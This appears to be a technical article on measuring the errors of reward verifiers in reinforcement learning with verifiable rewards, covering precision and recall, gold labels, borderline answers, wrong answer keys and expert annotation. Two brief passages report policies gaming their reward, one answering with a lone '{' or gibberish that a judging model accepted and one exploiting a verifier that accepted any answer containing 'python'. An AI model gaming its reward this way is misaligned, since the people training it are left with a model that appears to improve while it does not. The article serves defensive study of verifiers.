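# Gold-labelled audit sets for measuring the errors of reward verifiers

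## What a verifier gets wrong and why measuring it needs a reference

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a machine can check, mainly mathematics and programming. The model being trained, called the policy, answers each problem several times. An automatic grader, called the verifier, gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. The training algorithm then makes the policy more likely to produce answers like the accepted ones. No person reads the answers, which makes the method cheap but also means that the policy learns from the verifier's mistakes.

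Researchers measure a verifier's mistakes by auditing it. They collect outputs, called the audit set, and compare the verifier's verdict on each one with a reference judgment, called the gold label.

### Three kinds of verifier

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors and group verifiers by what they compare an output with. An answer checker extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a stored answer, the answer key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a trigonometry problem with the key π/4, where the checker rejected the policy's answer of 45°, which is the same angle. Answer checkers can also accept wrong answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found one that tolerates a difference of one part in ten thousand and therefore accepts 10,001 when the key is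 10,000.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and accepts it if the results are as expected. It catches only the mistakes that those inputs expose. If the tests for a sorting function contain no list with repeated values, a program that drops duplicates will pass.

A judging model is a language model that reads the output, usually alongside the answer key, and gives a verdict. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small one, and it judged a fixed set of answers better than it had before fine-tuning. But it failed when used to train a policy. After about 450 iterations, the reward it gave rose sharply while the policy's real performance did not, because the policy had started answering with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, and the judging model accepted both.

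### Precision, recall and the error rates

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs and we know for certain which are correct. There are 600 correct outputs and 400 incorrect ones. The verifier accepts 540 of the correct outputs and 8 of the incorrect ones.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output correct | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Output incorrect | 8 | 392 | 400 |
| Total | 548 | 452 | 1,000 |

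"Accept" counts as the positive verdict. A false positive is then an incorrect output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. Four rates follow from the table:

- Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct: 540 of 548, or 0.985.
- Recall is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts: 540 of 600, or 0.90. Medicine calls this sensitivity.
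- The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts: 8 of 400, or 0.02. It equals one minus what medicine calls specificity.
- The false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects: 60 of 600, or 0.10. It is one minus recall.

Precision depends on how often the policy is correct, even if the verifier stays the same. If this verifier grades 1,000 outputs from a weaker policy, of which only 100 are correct, and its two error rates don't change, it accepts 90 correct outputs and 18 incorrect ones. Its precision drops from 0.985 to 0.83.

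Published figures sometimes confuse the two denominators. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent of which were correct. Xin's paper, among others, has since called this a "false-negative rate" of about 38 percent, but it is a share of the rejected outputs, not of the correct ones. The two quantities are close in the table above, where 60 of the 452 rejected outputs (13 percent) were correct and the false-negative rate was 10 percent, but they can differ widely. If everything the checker accepted was correct, the 38.5 percent would correspond to a false-negative rate of 28 percent with half of all outputs accepted, and 78 percent with one in ten accepted.

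A verifier can also crash or run out of time on an output. One of the four answer checkers that Xin audited returned a verdict on only 87.3 percent of a set of correct answers, and accepted every answer it judged. Its recall is 1 if the auditor leaves out the answers without a verdict and 0.873 if the auditor counts them as rejections. The second figure is the one that matters for training when the training code gives no reward to an output without a verdict.

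### What the error rates do to training

The simplest assumption is that the verifier errs at random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is actually correct. Under that assumption, a correct output in the example receives an average reward of 0.90 and an incorrect one receives 0.02. The difference, recall minus false-positive rate, is called Youden's index, or J. It is 0.88 here and would be 1 for a perfect verifier.

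J matters because the usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), updates the policy using the gap in reward between correct and incorrect answers. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which cancels anything that raises all rewards equally. It then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the normalised gap as J/σ. With 60 percent of outputs correct, a perfect verifier gives a gap of 2.04 and the verifier in the example gives 1.77, about 87 percent as large.

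From this they obtain an equation for p, the probability that the policy gives an incorrect answer:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. Every factor other than J is positive as long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J alone determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p shrinks towards zero, more slowly the smaller J is. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs while artificially flipping rewards, and accuracy on unseen problems rose or fell according to the sign of J, as the equation predicts.

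The equation predicts the direction of learning well, but the final result less well. Gupta and Joshi's table of the same experiments gives a score of 20.8 for training without noise. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Verifiers with the same J can therefore lead to different scores, and an audit that reports only J does not show this difference. The result also depends on the policy being trained. In another study in the survey, one model still reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40 percent of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. A different model collapsed at 30 percent, where J is 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning.

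Error rates also enter training directly, as inputs to proposed corrections. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward by

(reward − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

Their backward correction needs both error rates. With the rates in the example, it gives an accepted output a reward of 1.114 and a rejected one −0.023. The verifier accepts correct outputs nine times in ten, so their average reward is exactly 1, and the average for incorrect outputs is exactly 0. Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It weights the update for an accepted output by 0.10 and for a rejected one by −0.90, so the weights average 0 for correct outputs and −0.88 for incorrect ones. The expected update then points in the same direction as it would with a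 perfect verifier.

Both corrections depend on accurate error rates, but wrong rates affect them to different degrees. Cai and colleagues set the true rates at 0.1 for false positives and 0.2 for false negatives, then gave the algorithms wrong values. The backward correction performed worse as they overstated the rates, because higher rates shrink its denominator and magnify the noise. The forward correction's performance hardly changed when the assumed false-negative rate was near the true one.

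All of this assumes that the verifier's errors are random. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger do more harm than their rate suggests. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on arithmetic problems with a verifier that accepted every answer containing the word "python". The policy's true success rate fell to almost zero. They found that such a collapse can start from a very low false-positive rate.

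### How widely measured rates vary

The rates that Gupta and Joshi collected vary greatly between verifiers. The table gives three examples. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and J is one minus the sum of the two rates.

| Verifier | Outputs | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.90 |
| Judging model | MATH-500 | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.50 |
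| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Calibration sets with artificially corrupted answers | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 |

The running example's verifier is close to the answer checker in the top row. Answer checkers are mostly similar to this one on mathematics, with precision of at least 0.99 and average recall between 0.86 and 0.93. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, their recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58. Judging models tend to accept too many wrong answers, but AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. Nearly all of its errors are rejections of correct answers, though its J is close to that of the judging model above it.

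Test suites don't consistently err in one direction either. Tests written by people usually err by accepting wrong programs. For 28.5 percent of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed. This figure is a share of tasks, not a false-positive rate, which would be the share of wrong patches that pass. Tests written by language models erred the other way in the same study, where 61.9 percent were defective and rejected the reference repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on which of the three kinds it belongs to.

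A single verifier's error rates also vary with the model it judges. In one study, a judging model without an answer key rejected 68 percent of a weak model's incorrect answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's, so its false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Because the study did not involve training, it is indirect evidence about what happens as a policy improves. But it is enough to justify the survey's advice to report both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

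### Gold labels in place of the truth

Calculating any of the rates above requires knowing whether each output is actually correct. Egashira and colleagues knew this because they chose sums of decimal numbers, for which a program can compute the right answer. They note that in ordinary training, a verifier that is always right is often too expensive to run or technically infeasible, which is why people train with an imperfect one.

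An auditor has gold labels instead, which can come from people or from a language model. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote the verifiers, programs that check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the paper's authors, who had graduate training in the relevant fields, then independently judged 101 outputs that the verifiers had accepted and 76 that they had rejected. Huang and colleagues took the labels for their 8,000 examples from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 examples, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.93.

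Close agreement with two people does not guarantee correct labels, and some references are much less reliable. Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programs that pass a weak test suite and fail a more extensive one; on inspection, only about half of these apparent false positives had real bugs. An audit that treated the extensive suite as correct would have counted about twice as many false positives as there were. An audit tabulates verdicts against labels, so a wrong label puts an output in the wrong row.

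## What a gold label says: true answers, answer keys and borderline cases

Whether a label is wrong depends on what the auditor wants it to record. "Correct" can mean that the final answer matches the answer key, that the answer is true, or that the reasoning behind it is valid too. The three usually agree, but when they don't, a verifier's error rate depends on which meaning the auditor chose.

Suppose a problem asks for 16/64 in lowest terms. The policy cancels the 6 on top against the 6 below and answers 1/4. The answer is true, but the method is invalid (it would also turn 16/63 into 1/3). Suppose also that the answer key has a misprint and gives 1/5. An answer checker compares 1/4 with 1/5 and rejects the output. An auditor who labels by the key counts no error, because the two answers differ. An auditor who labels by truth counts a false negative. An auditor who requires valid reasoning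 agrees with the rejection, although this agreement is luck because the checker compared only the answers.

The 1,000 outputs of the running example show how much this can matter. Read "correct" in that table as "the final answer is true", and take the verifier to be an answer checker. Then add some invented detail:

- Of the 60 true answers that it rejects, 30 clash with a wrong key. The other 30 match the key, but in a form that the checker doesn't recognise.
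- Of the 8 false answers that it accepts, 6 repeat a wrong key and 2 slip through a numerical tolerance.
- One in ten of the true answers rests on a flawed argument: 54 of the accepted ones and 6 of the rejected ones.

| What the label records | Correct outputs | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer matches the key | 576 | 0.948 | 0.005 | 0.996 |
| The answer is true | 600 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.985 |
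| The answer is true and the reasoning valid | 540 | 0.90 | 0.135 | 0.887 |

In the top row, the 30 true answers that disagree with a wrong key count as incorrect, and the 6 false answers that match a wrong key count as correct. That leaves 576 correct outputs, of which the checker accepts 546. In the bottom row, the checker accepts 62 of the 460 incorrect outputs, a false-positive rate almost seven times the rate when the labels record true answers. The checker's 1,000 verdicts are the same throughout, so published recalls of 0.948 and 0.90 could come from the same verifier or from two equally good ones.

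The right target for the labels depends on their purpose. Someone choosing between two answer-matching programs can label answers by whether they agree with the answer key. Someone who wants to know what the policy will learn about the world needs labels for whether answers are true, and someone training a model to write proofs needs labels for the reasoning.

### How written rules fix the target

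Auditors settle this by specifying what annotators should compare. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, trained a judging model for scientific answers and built an audit set of 2,500 outputs to test such models. Each item consists of a question, a reference answer, a response and a label. Annotators decided whether the response's answer was equivalent to the reference answer, and two answers counted as equivalent if each could be transformed into the other. This rule takes the reference answer as given, so annotators have no reason to check whether it is true or whether the response's argument is sound. Under this rule, the 1/4 above is labelled incorrect, and any output that arrives at the misprinted 1/5 is labelled correct, whatever its reasoning.

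Proofs often have no final number to compare, so the grader assesses the argument instead. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs written by AI models. They passed a proof if its flaws were minor and looked easy to patch, which is roughly the standard a journal uses to accept a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores varied slightly. Gold labels for valid reasoning therefore need their own rule for how serious a flaw must be to fail a proof.

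Rules also have to cover the format of an answer. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight benchmarks of cybersecurity knowledge and found that none was designed to test whether a model follows a format. Yet for the worst-affected model, switching the program that extracts the answer changed the score by 79.7 percentage points (the median change was 1.3). If a benchmark doesn't aim to test format, a gold label should count a right answer in an unexpected format as correct, and a failure to extract that answer is a false negative.

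Problem setters can prevent some borderline cases. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, requires the model to submit a short Python function that returns an object of a stated type, often an integer. This format removes most questions about notation. But the function must also finish within 30 seconds, so someone still has to decide whether a true answer that takes 40 seconds to compute is a correct output.

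### Borderline equivalences

An unreduced fraction is the easiest of the common borderline cases. The fraction 2/4 equals 1/2, so it is a true answer unless the problem asked for lowest terms. Expressions with variables are harder to judge. To make their audit set more difficult, Zheng and colleagues had language models rewrite reference answers in other forms, and their instructions pair (x² − 1)/(x + 1) with x − 1. The two are equal except at x = −1, where the fraction is undefined. This difference wouldn't matter in most problems, but in a problem about the domain of a function it could determine whether the answer is correct.

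*AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives a workable rule for missing units. Its verifier tries a library of small comparison programs before turning to a judging model. In one example, the question asks for a torque in newton metres, the key is 6.79 Nm and the output ends with 6.79. The program accepts the bare number because the question fixes the unit and the output contains only one final number. If the output gives several final numbers, or a unit the program doesn't handle, the program abstains and the judging model decides. Zheng and colleagues instructed the models to leave units out of the box around the final answer, so a missing unit in their data follows from the instructions.

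Rounding causes more trouble because you can get the rounded answer from the original but not the original from the rounded answer. Zheng and colleagues' instructions for rewriting answers also allow replacing π with 3.14159, sin x with x − x³/3!, and even the interval from 0 to 2 with the set {0, 1, 2}. Nobody can recover the original from any of these, so on a strict reading of their own rule they aren't equivalent. The instructions only produced candidates, and human experts labelled the ones in the audit set, but the examples show how loosely people use the word "equivalent". A rule for decimals has to state a tolerance, and the right tolerance depends on the question. Accepting 10,001 for 10,000, as the checker from the previous section did, would be fine for a measurement but wrong for a count.

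Sometimes an answer is correct only under an unstated assumption. Zhao and colleagues compare 1 + 3.14 with 1 + π. These are different answers in a problem that asks for an exact value, but 1 + 3.14 is acceptable in an applied problem where the setter expects a rounded π. An annotator who sees the key and the answer but not the question can only guess which case applies. The paper's examples also include a convention that is too lenient. The genotypes AaCCRr and AaCCrr differ only in the case of one letter, so a program that converts everything to lower case before comparing will treat them as the same.

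Conventions like these can change which model looks better. Berriche and colleagues compared two pairs of closely similar tasks, each with one task from the benchmark CTI-Bench and one from AthenaBench. The tasks in each pair ranked the same ten models in quite different orders, with rank correlations of only 0.29 and 0.24 (Kendall's tau-b, where 1 means the same order). The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to scoring conventions: whether a partly right answer earns partial credit, and whether a different name for the same thing counts as a match.

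Zhao and colleagues derive some of their conventions from cases where the verifier disagrees with the label. They have a language model propose a rule for each recurring kind of disagreement, and turn a rule into code only if it makes no new errors on a pool of 5,000 labelled examples. An "error" here is a disagreement with the label, so the method learns the annotators' practices, including their bad habits. The finished verifier agrees with the labels of four benchmarks 93 percent of the time on average. When Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements by hand, they attributed 53 to annotation problems or ambiguity and 27 to the verifier. If those 80 are typical, the verifier is clearly wrong in about a third of the cases where it disagrees with the benchmark labels.

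### Ruling on borderline cases or leaving them out

An auditor can rule on borderline cases by convention, or mark them undecidable and drop them from the calculation. Ruling on them keeps every output, but the error rates then depend on a convention that someone else might have set differently. Dropping them seems more cautious and is common. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, kept only outputs on which all the experts agreed, which removes many borderline cases along with annotators' plain mistakes.

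Dropping borderline cases changes the measured error rates. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 outputs are borderline and the original table counted all 50 as correct. The verifier accepts 10 of them and rejects 40.

| Treatment of the 50 borderline outputs | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 540/600 = 0.90 | 8/400 = 0.02 | 0.985 |
| All incorrect | 530/550 = 0.964 | 18/450 = 0.04 | 0.967 |
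| Left out | 530/550 = 0.964 | 8/400 = 0.02 | 0.985 |

Leaving out borderline outputs always gives the recall of the strict ruling and the false-positive rate of the lenient one. Here those are the higher recall and the lower false-positive rate, a combination that neither ruling gives. The same will happen with any verifier that accepts borderline outputs less often than clearly correct ones and more often than clearly incorrect ones.

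The verifier gives every output a reward during training, so the policy learns from the 50 borderline outputs whatever the auditor does with them. An auditor who leaves cases out should at least report how many there were and how many of them the verifier accepted, so that readers can work out the error rates with those cases counted as either correct or incorrect.

### Wrong answer keys

Recent audits have found large numbers of wrong answers in answer keys. MedCalc-Bench is a benchmark in which a model reads a patient's case report and computes one of 55 medical scores. Its makers produced the reference answers partly by machine. GPT-3.5 matched reports with scores, GPT-4 extracted the patient's values, and scripts did the arithmetic. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 answers in the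 test set. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each answer and the record of its derivation, and flagged the answer if at least four runs found a clinically significant error. This flagged 279 answers, or 26.6 percent.

The errors came from every stage. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin, which gave the patient a physiologically impossible albumin level. In another, a script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, added 3, 4 and 5 and got 16 because it counted the 4 twice. In a third, the question itself was at fault: it asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low, so no number would be a right answer.

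Ye and colleagues then had the same model recompute the answers without seeing the originals. At least 286 of the original answers (27.3 percent) either differed from the new value by more than the benchmark's 5 percent tolerance or belonged to questions the model judged unanswerable. The two shares are close, but because one model produced both, their similarity does little to rule out mistakes that the model makes consistently.

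Better evidence comes from three physicians who computed answers for 50 cases, one physician per case. The recomputed answers matched the physicians' in 37 cases, and the original answers matched them in 10. Ye and colleagues chose cases where the original and recomputed answers differed widely, so the original answers' 20 percent match rate is not their accuracy across the benchmark. For the whole test set, they project that 19.8 percent of the original answers and at most 9.2 percent of the recomputed ones are wrong, assuming that every answer the recomputation didn't flag is right. The physician comparison was also more lenient than the benchmark, because it allowed a one-point difference on whole-number scores below 20, where a 5 percent tolerance allows none.

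In some of the disputed cases, the physician's answer was only one of several defensible ones. Many reports follow a patient over weeks, and the question doesn't specify which day's score to compute. Other scores depend on which guideline the reader follows. To compare methadone with morphine, American guidance from before 2023 multiplied daily doses above 60 mg by 12, and the current guidance multiplies them by 4.7, so 80 mg of methadone counts as either 960 or 376 mg of morphine. For questions that nobody can answer from the report, Ye and colleagues changed the key to "N/A", so that a model earns credit for declining to answer. Deleting those questions would hide how a verifier treats refusals.

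Ye and colleagues also tested how the choice of answer key affects training. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using GRPO with identical settings, one on the original answers and one on the recomputed ones. The copy trained on the recomputed answers scored 71.4 percent on the test set, and the other scored 62.6 percent. But they graded both copies against the recomputed answers, not the physicians' answers, so the first copy had the advantage of training on the conventions that the test used. The experiment shows that the choice of key changes what a model learns. The evidence that the first copy learned better medicine is indirect and comes from the 50 physician cases.

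Answer keys written by experts can be wrong on a similar scale. Expert mathematicians write and review the problems in FrontierMath, but when Epoch AI reviewed a random subsample a second time, it found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's web page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

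The 42 percent is the share of problems with any error, and some of those errors may be flawed problem statements rather than wrong keys. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical and reports that all models score higher on the new version while their ranking stays similar. Scores would rise if true answers had been failing against wrong keys, but removing impossible problems would also raise them. The similar ranking is somewhat reassuring for people who compare models, but it doesn't help anyone who used the old keys to estimate a false-negative rate, because that rate would have been too high or too low depending on what the estimate was for.

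Figures from such audits are easy to misread. In their audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these, confirmed 238 (23.8 percent) as wrong keys and cleared 653. Berriche and colleagues state that the 23.8 percent is the precision of their flags, not the share of wrong keys in the benchmarks. The 238 wrong keys are about half a percent of the 48,662 questions in the eight benchmarks, but that isn't the error rate either, because a wrong key that most models agree with never gets flagged. MedCalc-Bench's 26.6 percent is the share of all test answers that were flagged, and some of those flags will be mistaken.

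### Whether a wrong key is the verifier's error

People who build matching programs have a reasonable case for not counting errors caused by wrong answer keys. Zheng and colleagues define verification as deciding whether an output is equivalent to the reference answer. A program that does this perfectly will still reject the correct answer 1/4 if the key is 1/5. Improving the program can't fix this and can even make it worse, because a program that recognises more ways of writing an answer will also accept more ways of writing the wrong answer in the key. When two programs are compared using the same faulty keys, counting these errors also makes it harder to tell which program is better.

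The opposing argument is that if the reward should track truth, the relevant verifier is the program together with its key, since the policy receives only the resulting reward. Ye and colleagues argue along these lines that a benchmark with wrong answers becomes a "biased teacher" once people train on it. The way GRPO works supports this argument. A wrong key affects the grading of every answer to its problem, whereas random errors affect scattered outputs. If none of the policy's answers matches the wrong key, they all receive 0, so subtracting the group's average leaves 0 and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If some match, they receive 1 while the correct answers receive 0, and the update pushes the policy towards the mistake. A faulty script like the one for the Glasgow Coma Scale can repeat the same mistake across many patients, which gives the policy a pattern to learn.

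The second argument seems stronger for an audit of a reward. The first is still right about the remedy, so it helps to count the two sources of error separately. The same applies to a test suite with a wrong expected result. In the running example, the matching program caused 30 of the 60 false negatives and wrong keys caused the other 30, each 5 percent of the true answers. A perfect matching program would halve the false-negative rate from 0.10 to 0.05 but lower the false-positive rate only from 0.02 to 0.015, because 6 of the 8 false positives repeat a wrong key. Removing the remaining errors requires correcting the wrong keys, which an auditor can find only with gold labels that don't come from the same keys.

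## Labels from human experts

Most audits give experts a reference answer or solution and ask them to judge an output against it, although an expert who works the problem out independently doesn't need one. How trustworthy the labels are depends on the procedure.

Two papers describe their audits of verifiers in enough detail to compare. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit set of 3,989 outputs in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology for testing judging models. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) audits a verifier for university-level mathematics, mostly proofs. The paper calls its method pessimistic because a language model reviews each output eight times and the verifier accepts the output only if no review finds a substantive error.

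### Choosing experts and writing guidelines

A mathematician who is an expert on topology may be little better than a good student on probability. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, therefore gave its 48 evaluators only problems in areas where they had published. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, the main graders marked answers to their own questions. As a check, several people independently regraded 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade in 56.2 percent of 144 pairwise comparisons and came within one point in 89.6 percent. *IMProofBench* argues that the main graders should do better because they know their own questions. This is plausible, but the regrading didn't measure whether they do.

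Annotation guidelines explain how to apply the chosen definition of "correct". Li and colleagues' annotators judged whether an output agreed with the reference answer, using guidelines that included rules for recurring cases. Under these rules, "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" count as the same answer, and an output that derives the right result but states a wrong final answer counts as incorrect.

Guidelines for grading proofs also have to allow for unfamiliar methods, since an expert who has just read the reference solution may mark down a proof that uses a different method. Fang and colleagues told annotators to accept alternative methods and valid shortcuts, and not to reject a proof over style or notation. The *QEDBENCH* instructions likewise gave full credit to any logically complete proof.

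Experts can still differ over how much detail a proof needs. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, graded solutions to olympiad problems from 0 to 7, partly because such differences matter less on a finer scale. But an auditor who uses their scale must decide whether a 6 ("almost correct, minor errors") counts as correct.

A pilot shows whether experts read the guidelines the same way. Several of them label the same few dozen outputs, compare results and rewrite any rule they understood differently. They then relabel the pilot outputs or leave them out of the audit set, because the first labels followed the old rules.

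Li and colleagues revised their guidelines throughout the labelling. Annotators took ambiguous and disputed cases to a standards team, reached a consensus and recorded representative cases as guidance. This deals with problems that a small pilot would miss. But early labels may follow a rule that has since changed, so an auditor who works this way has to revisit them after each revision.

### What annotators should not see

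An annotator who knows that the verifier accepted an output may read it less critically. Some of the measured agreement would then come from the annotator deferring to the verifier. Knowing which model wrote the output can also bias labels, since people expect fewer mistakes from a model with a good reputation.

Fang and colleagues hid from annotators the model's identity, how it had been trained, the verifier's verdict and the number of reviews that had found no error. Like the verifier, they received the problem, the reference solution and the output divided into numbered steps. All the outputs in Li and colleagues' set came from one model, QwQ-32B, so knowing the source couldn't bias annotators towards one output over another.

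A reference solution can also mislead an annotator, but hiding it takes more work because the annotator must solve the problem. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid the reference solutions in *VeRA*, where they audited answer keys rather than verifier verdicts. They had a language model write programs that generate new versions of competition problems and compute the answers. Six auditors with doctorates in science or mathematics solved the problems without seeing the code, then compared their answers with the program's. A senior auditor settled disagreements, and the team rejected any problem that remained unresolved.

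The first audit accepted 1,733 of 2,299 problems that the model had made harder than the originals. It found that some questions had two possible readings and that the program had computed the answer to only one. An annotator who already knew the program's answer could easily have adopted the same reading and missed the ambiguity.

### Recording, checking and freezing the labels

Fang and colleagues' annotators chose one of four labels: fully correct, correct with a non-substantive issue, substantive error, or unjudgeable. The first two count as correct. For a substantive error, the annotator also recorded the first wrong step and the type of mistake. Annotators gave a short justification for every label and rated their confidence as high, medium or low. A later reviewer can use the justifications to help tell whether two experts disagree about the mathematics or about the guidelines.

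One annotator labelled all 600 outputs in the audit, and a second labelled 180 of them without seeing the first one's labels. A third expert settled every disagreement over whether an output was correct, every unjudgeable case and every low-confidence label. Fang and colleagues report that the first two annotators agreed on 89.4 percent of the 180 outputs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.771.

Li and colleagues had two annotators label every output and an independent reviewer check the result. Two annotators then cross-checked a random sample of 800 outputs, 200 from each subject, and the agreement scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.92. These scores don't show that the annotators were more careful than Fang and colleagues', because comparing an answer with a reference is easier than judging a proof. A reviewer who sees the existing labels is also a weaker check than a second blind annotator, because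 it is easy to approve a label that looks reasonable.

Before looking at any human label, Fang and colleagues froze the verifier's prompts and settings, the rule for combining its reviews, the outputs and the sampling procedure. Otherwise, developers could adjust the verifier until it agreed with the labels, and the audit would measure only how well they had fitted it to those 600 outputs. The finished labels should also be frozen. If someone later finds a mistake, the auditor should issue a new version of the set and rescore every verifier on it. Fang and colleagues treat faulty problems similarly, removing them for every model and recomputing the scores.

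### How verifiers score against expert labels

Fang and colleagues sorted the outputs into four groups by how many of the eight reviews had found no error, then chose roughly equal numbers from each. This gave the annotators plenty of borderline cases to label. The researchers then weighted the results by each group's share of all outputs.

| Reviews finding no error | Share of all outputs | Correct according to experts |
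|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 (accepted) | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 2.8% |

The paper reports a "false-acceptance rate" of 8.7 percent, which is one minus precision rather than the false-positive rate. The table gives a recall of about 0.79 and a false-positive rate of about 0.07. Without the weights, the recall estimate would have been 0.49, because borderline outputs make up a much larger share of the audit set than of the outputs the verifier normally checks.

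The table also shows that rejecting outputs on a single objection excludes many correct ones. When exactly one of the eight reviews contained an objection, the experts judged the output correct about two times in three. These correct outputs make up roughly half of all the correct outputs that the verifier rejects. If the verifier accepted outputs with one objection, its recall would rise to about 0.90 and its false-positive rate to about 0.12.

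Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used expert labels for a much larger kind of output in *PaperBench*, a benchmark that asks AI agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. A rubric written with one of each paper's original authors divides the replication into pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in total across 20 papers. To test judging models, the researchers built an audit set called JudgeEval from partial replications of five papers, graded every requirement by hand and treated their grades as the truth.

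The judge they adopted, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It did best at checking whether a result matched the paper (0.94) and worst at judging from the source code whether the agent had implemented something correctly (0.72). A single score doesn't show this difference, which matters if a policy gets much of its reward for code.

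HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, has a far larger expert-labelled set. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), physicians graded 29,511 outputs against 34 shared criteria, giving 60,896 grades in total, or about two per output. The check compares the automatic grader's output with every physician's grade, computes F1 separately for "met" and "not met", and averages the two. When two physicians disagree about an output, no grader can match both, so a perfect score is impossible.

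The physicians' agreement with each other is therefore a better standard for graders than a perfect score of 1. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, made this comparison on 52 cases that also appear in HealthBench's public check. Automatic graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. The graders were thus 0.05 to 0.06 below the physicians, compared with about 0.33 below a perfect score.

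For proofs, Luong and colleagues released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proposed solutions to olympiad-level problems with grades from human experts. They grouped the grades into four categories of roughly equal size, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. OpenAI's o3 did best of the five 2025 models they tested, choosing the right category 54.0 percent of the time when given only the problem and the solution.

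In a separate test, Luong and colleagues gave an automatic grader a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. The grader's average scores for 14 models on the advanced problems had a correlation of 0.93 with the human averages. This is good evidence that the grader can rank models, but weaker evidence that it can supply accurate rewards. Errors on individual proofs partly cancel in an average over 30 problems, but a policy is rewarded for each output separately.

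Short answers were much easier to grade. On 800 expert-labelled outputs, Luong and colleagues' model for judging final answers rejected 8 of the 525 correct ones and accepted 1 of the 275 incorrect ones, which gives a recall of 0.985 and a false-positive rate of 0.004.

### Where experts go wrong

Experts' accuracy is difficult to measure because there are usually no better labels to compare theirs with. *JHealthBench-L* compares two physicians' labels with the final labels that remained after adjudication. The physicians agreed with each other on 75.6 percent of 911 items, and their F1 scores against the final labels were 0.858 and 0.898. These scores probably overstate the physicians' accuracy, because a mistake that both made could easily have remained in the final labels.

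Mistakes are easier to miss in long outputs. Those in Li and colleagues' set average 4,553 tokens (words or pieces of words), or several pages of reasoning. When both of Fang and colleagues' annotators rejected a proof, they named the same step as the first error in 52.8 percent of cases, and the steps they named were at most one apart in 76.9 percent. In some of the other cases, they disagreed about where a flaw begins. In others, one expert probably overlooked an earlier error and rejected the proof because of a later one. That expert would have accepted the proof if the overlooked error had been the only one.

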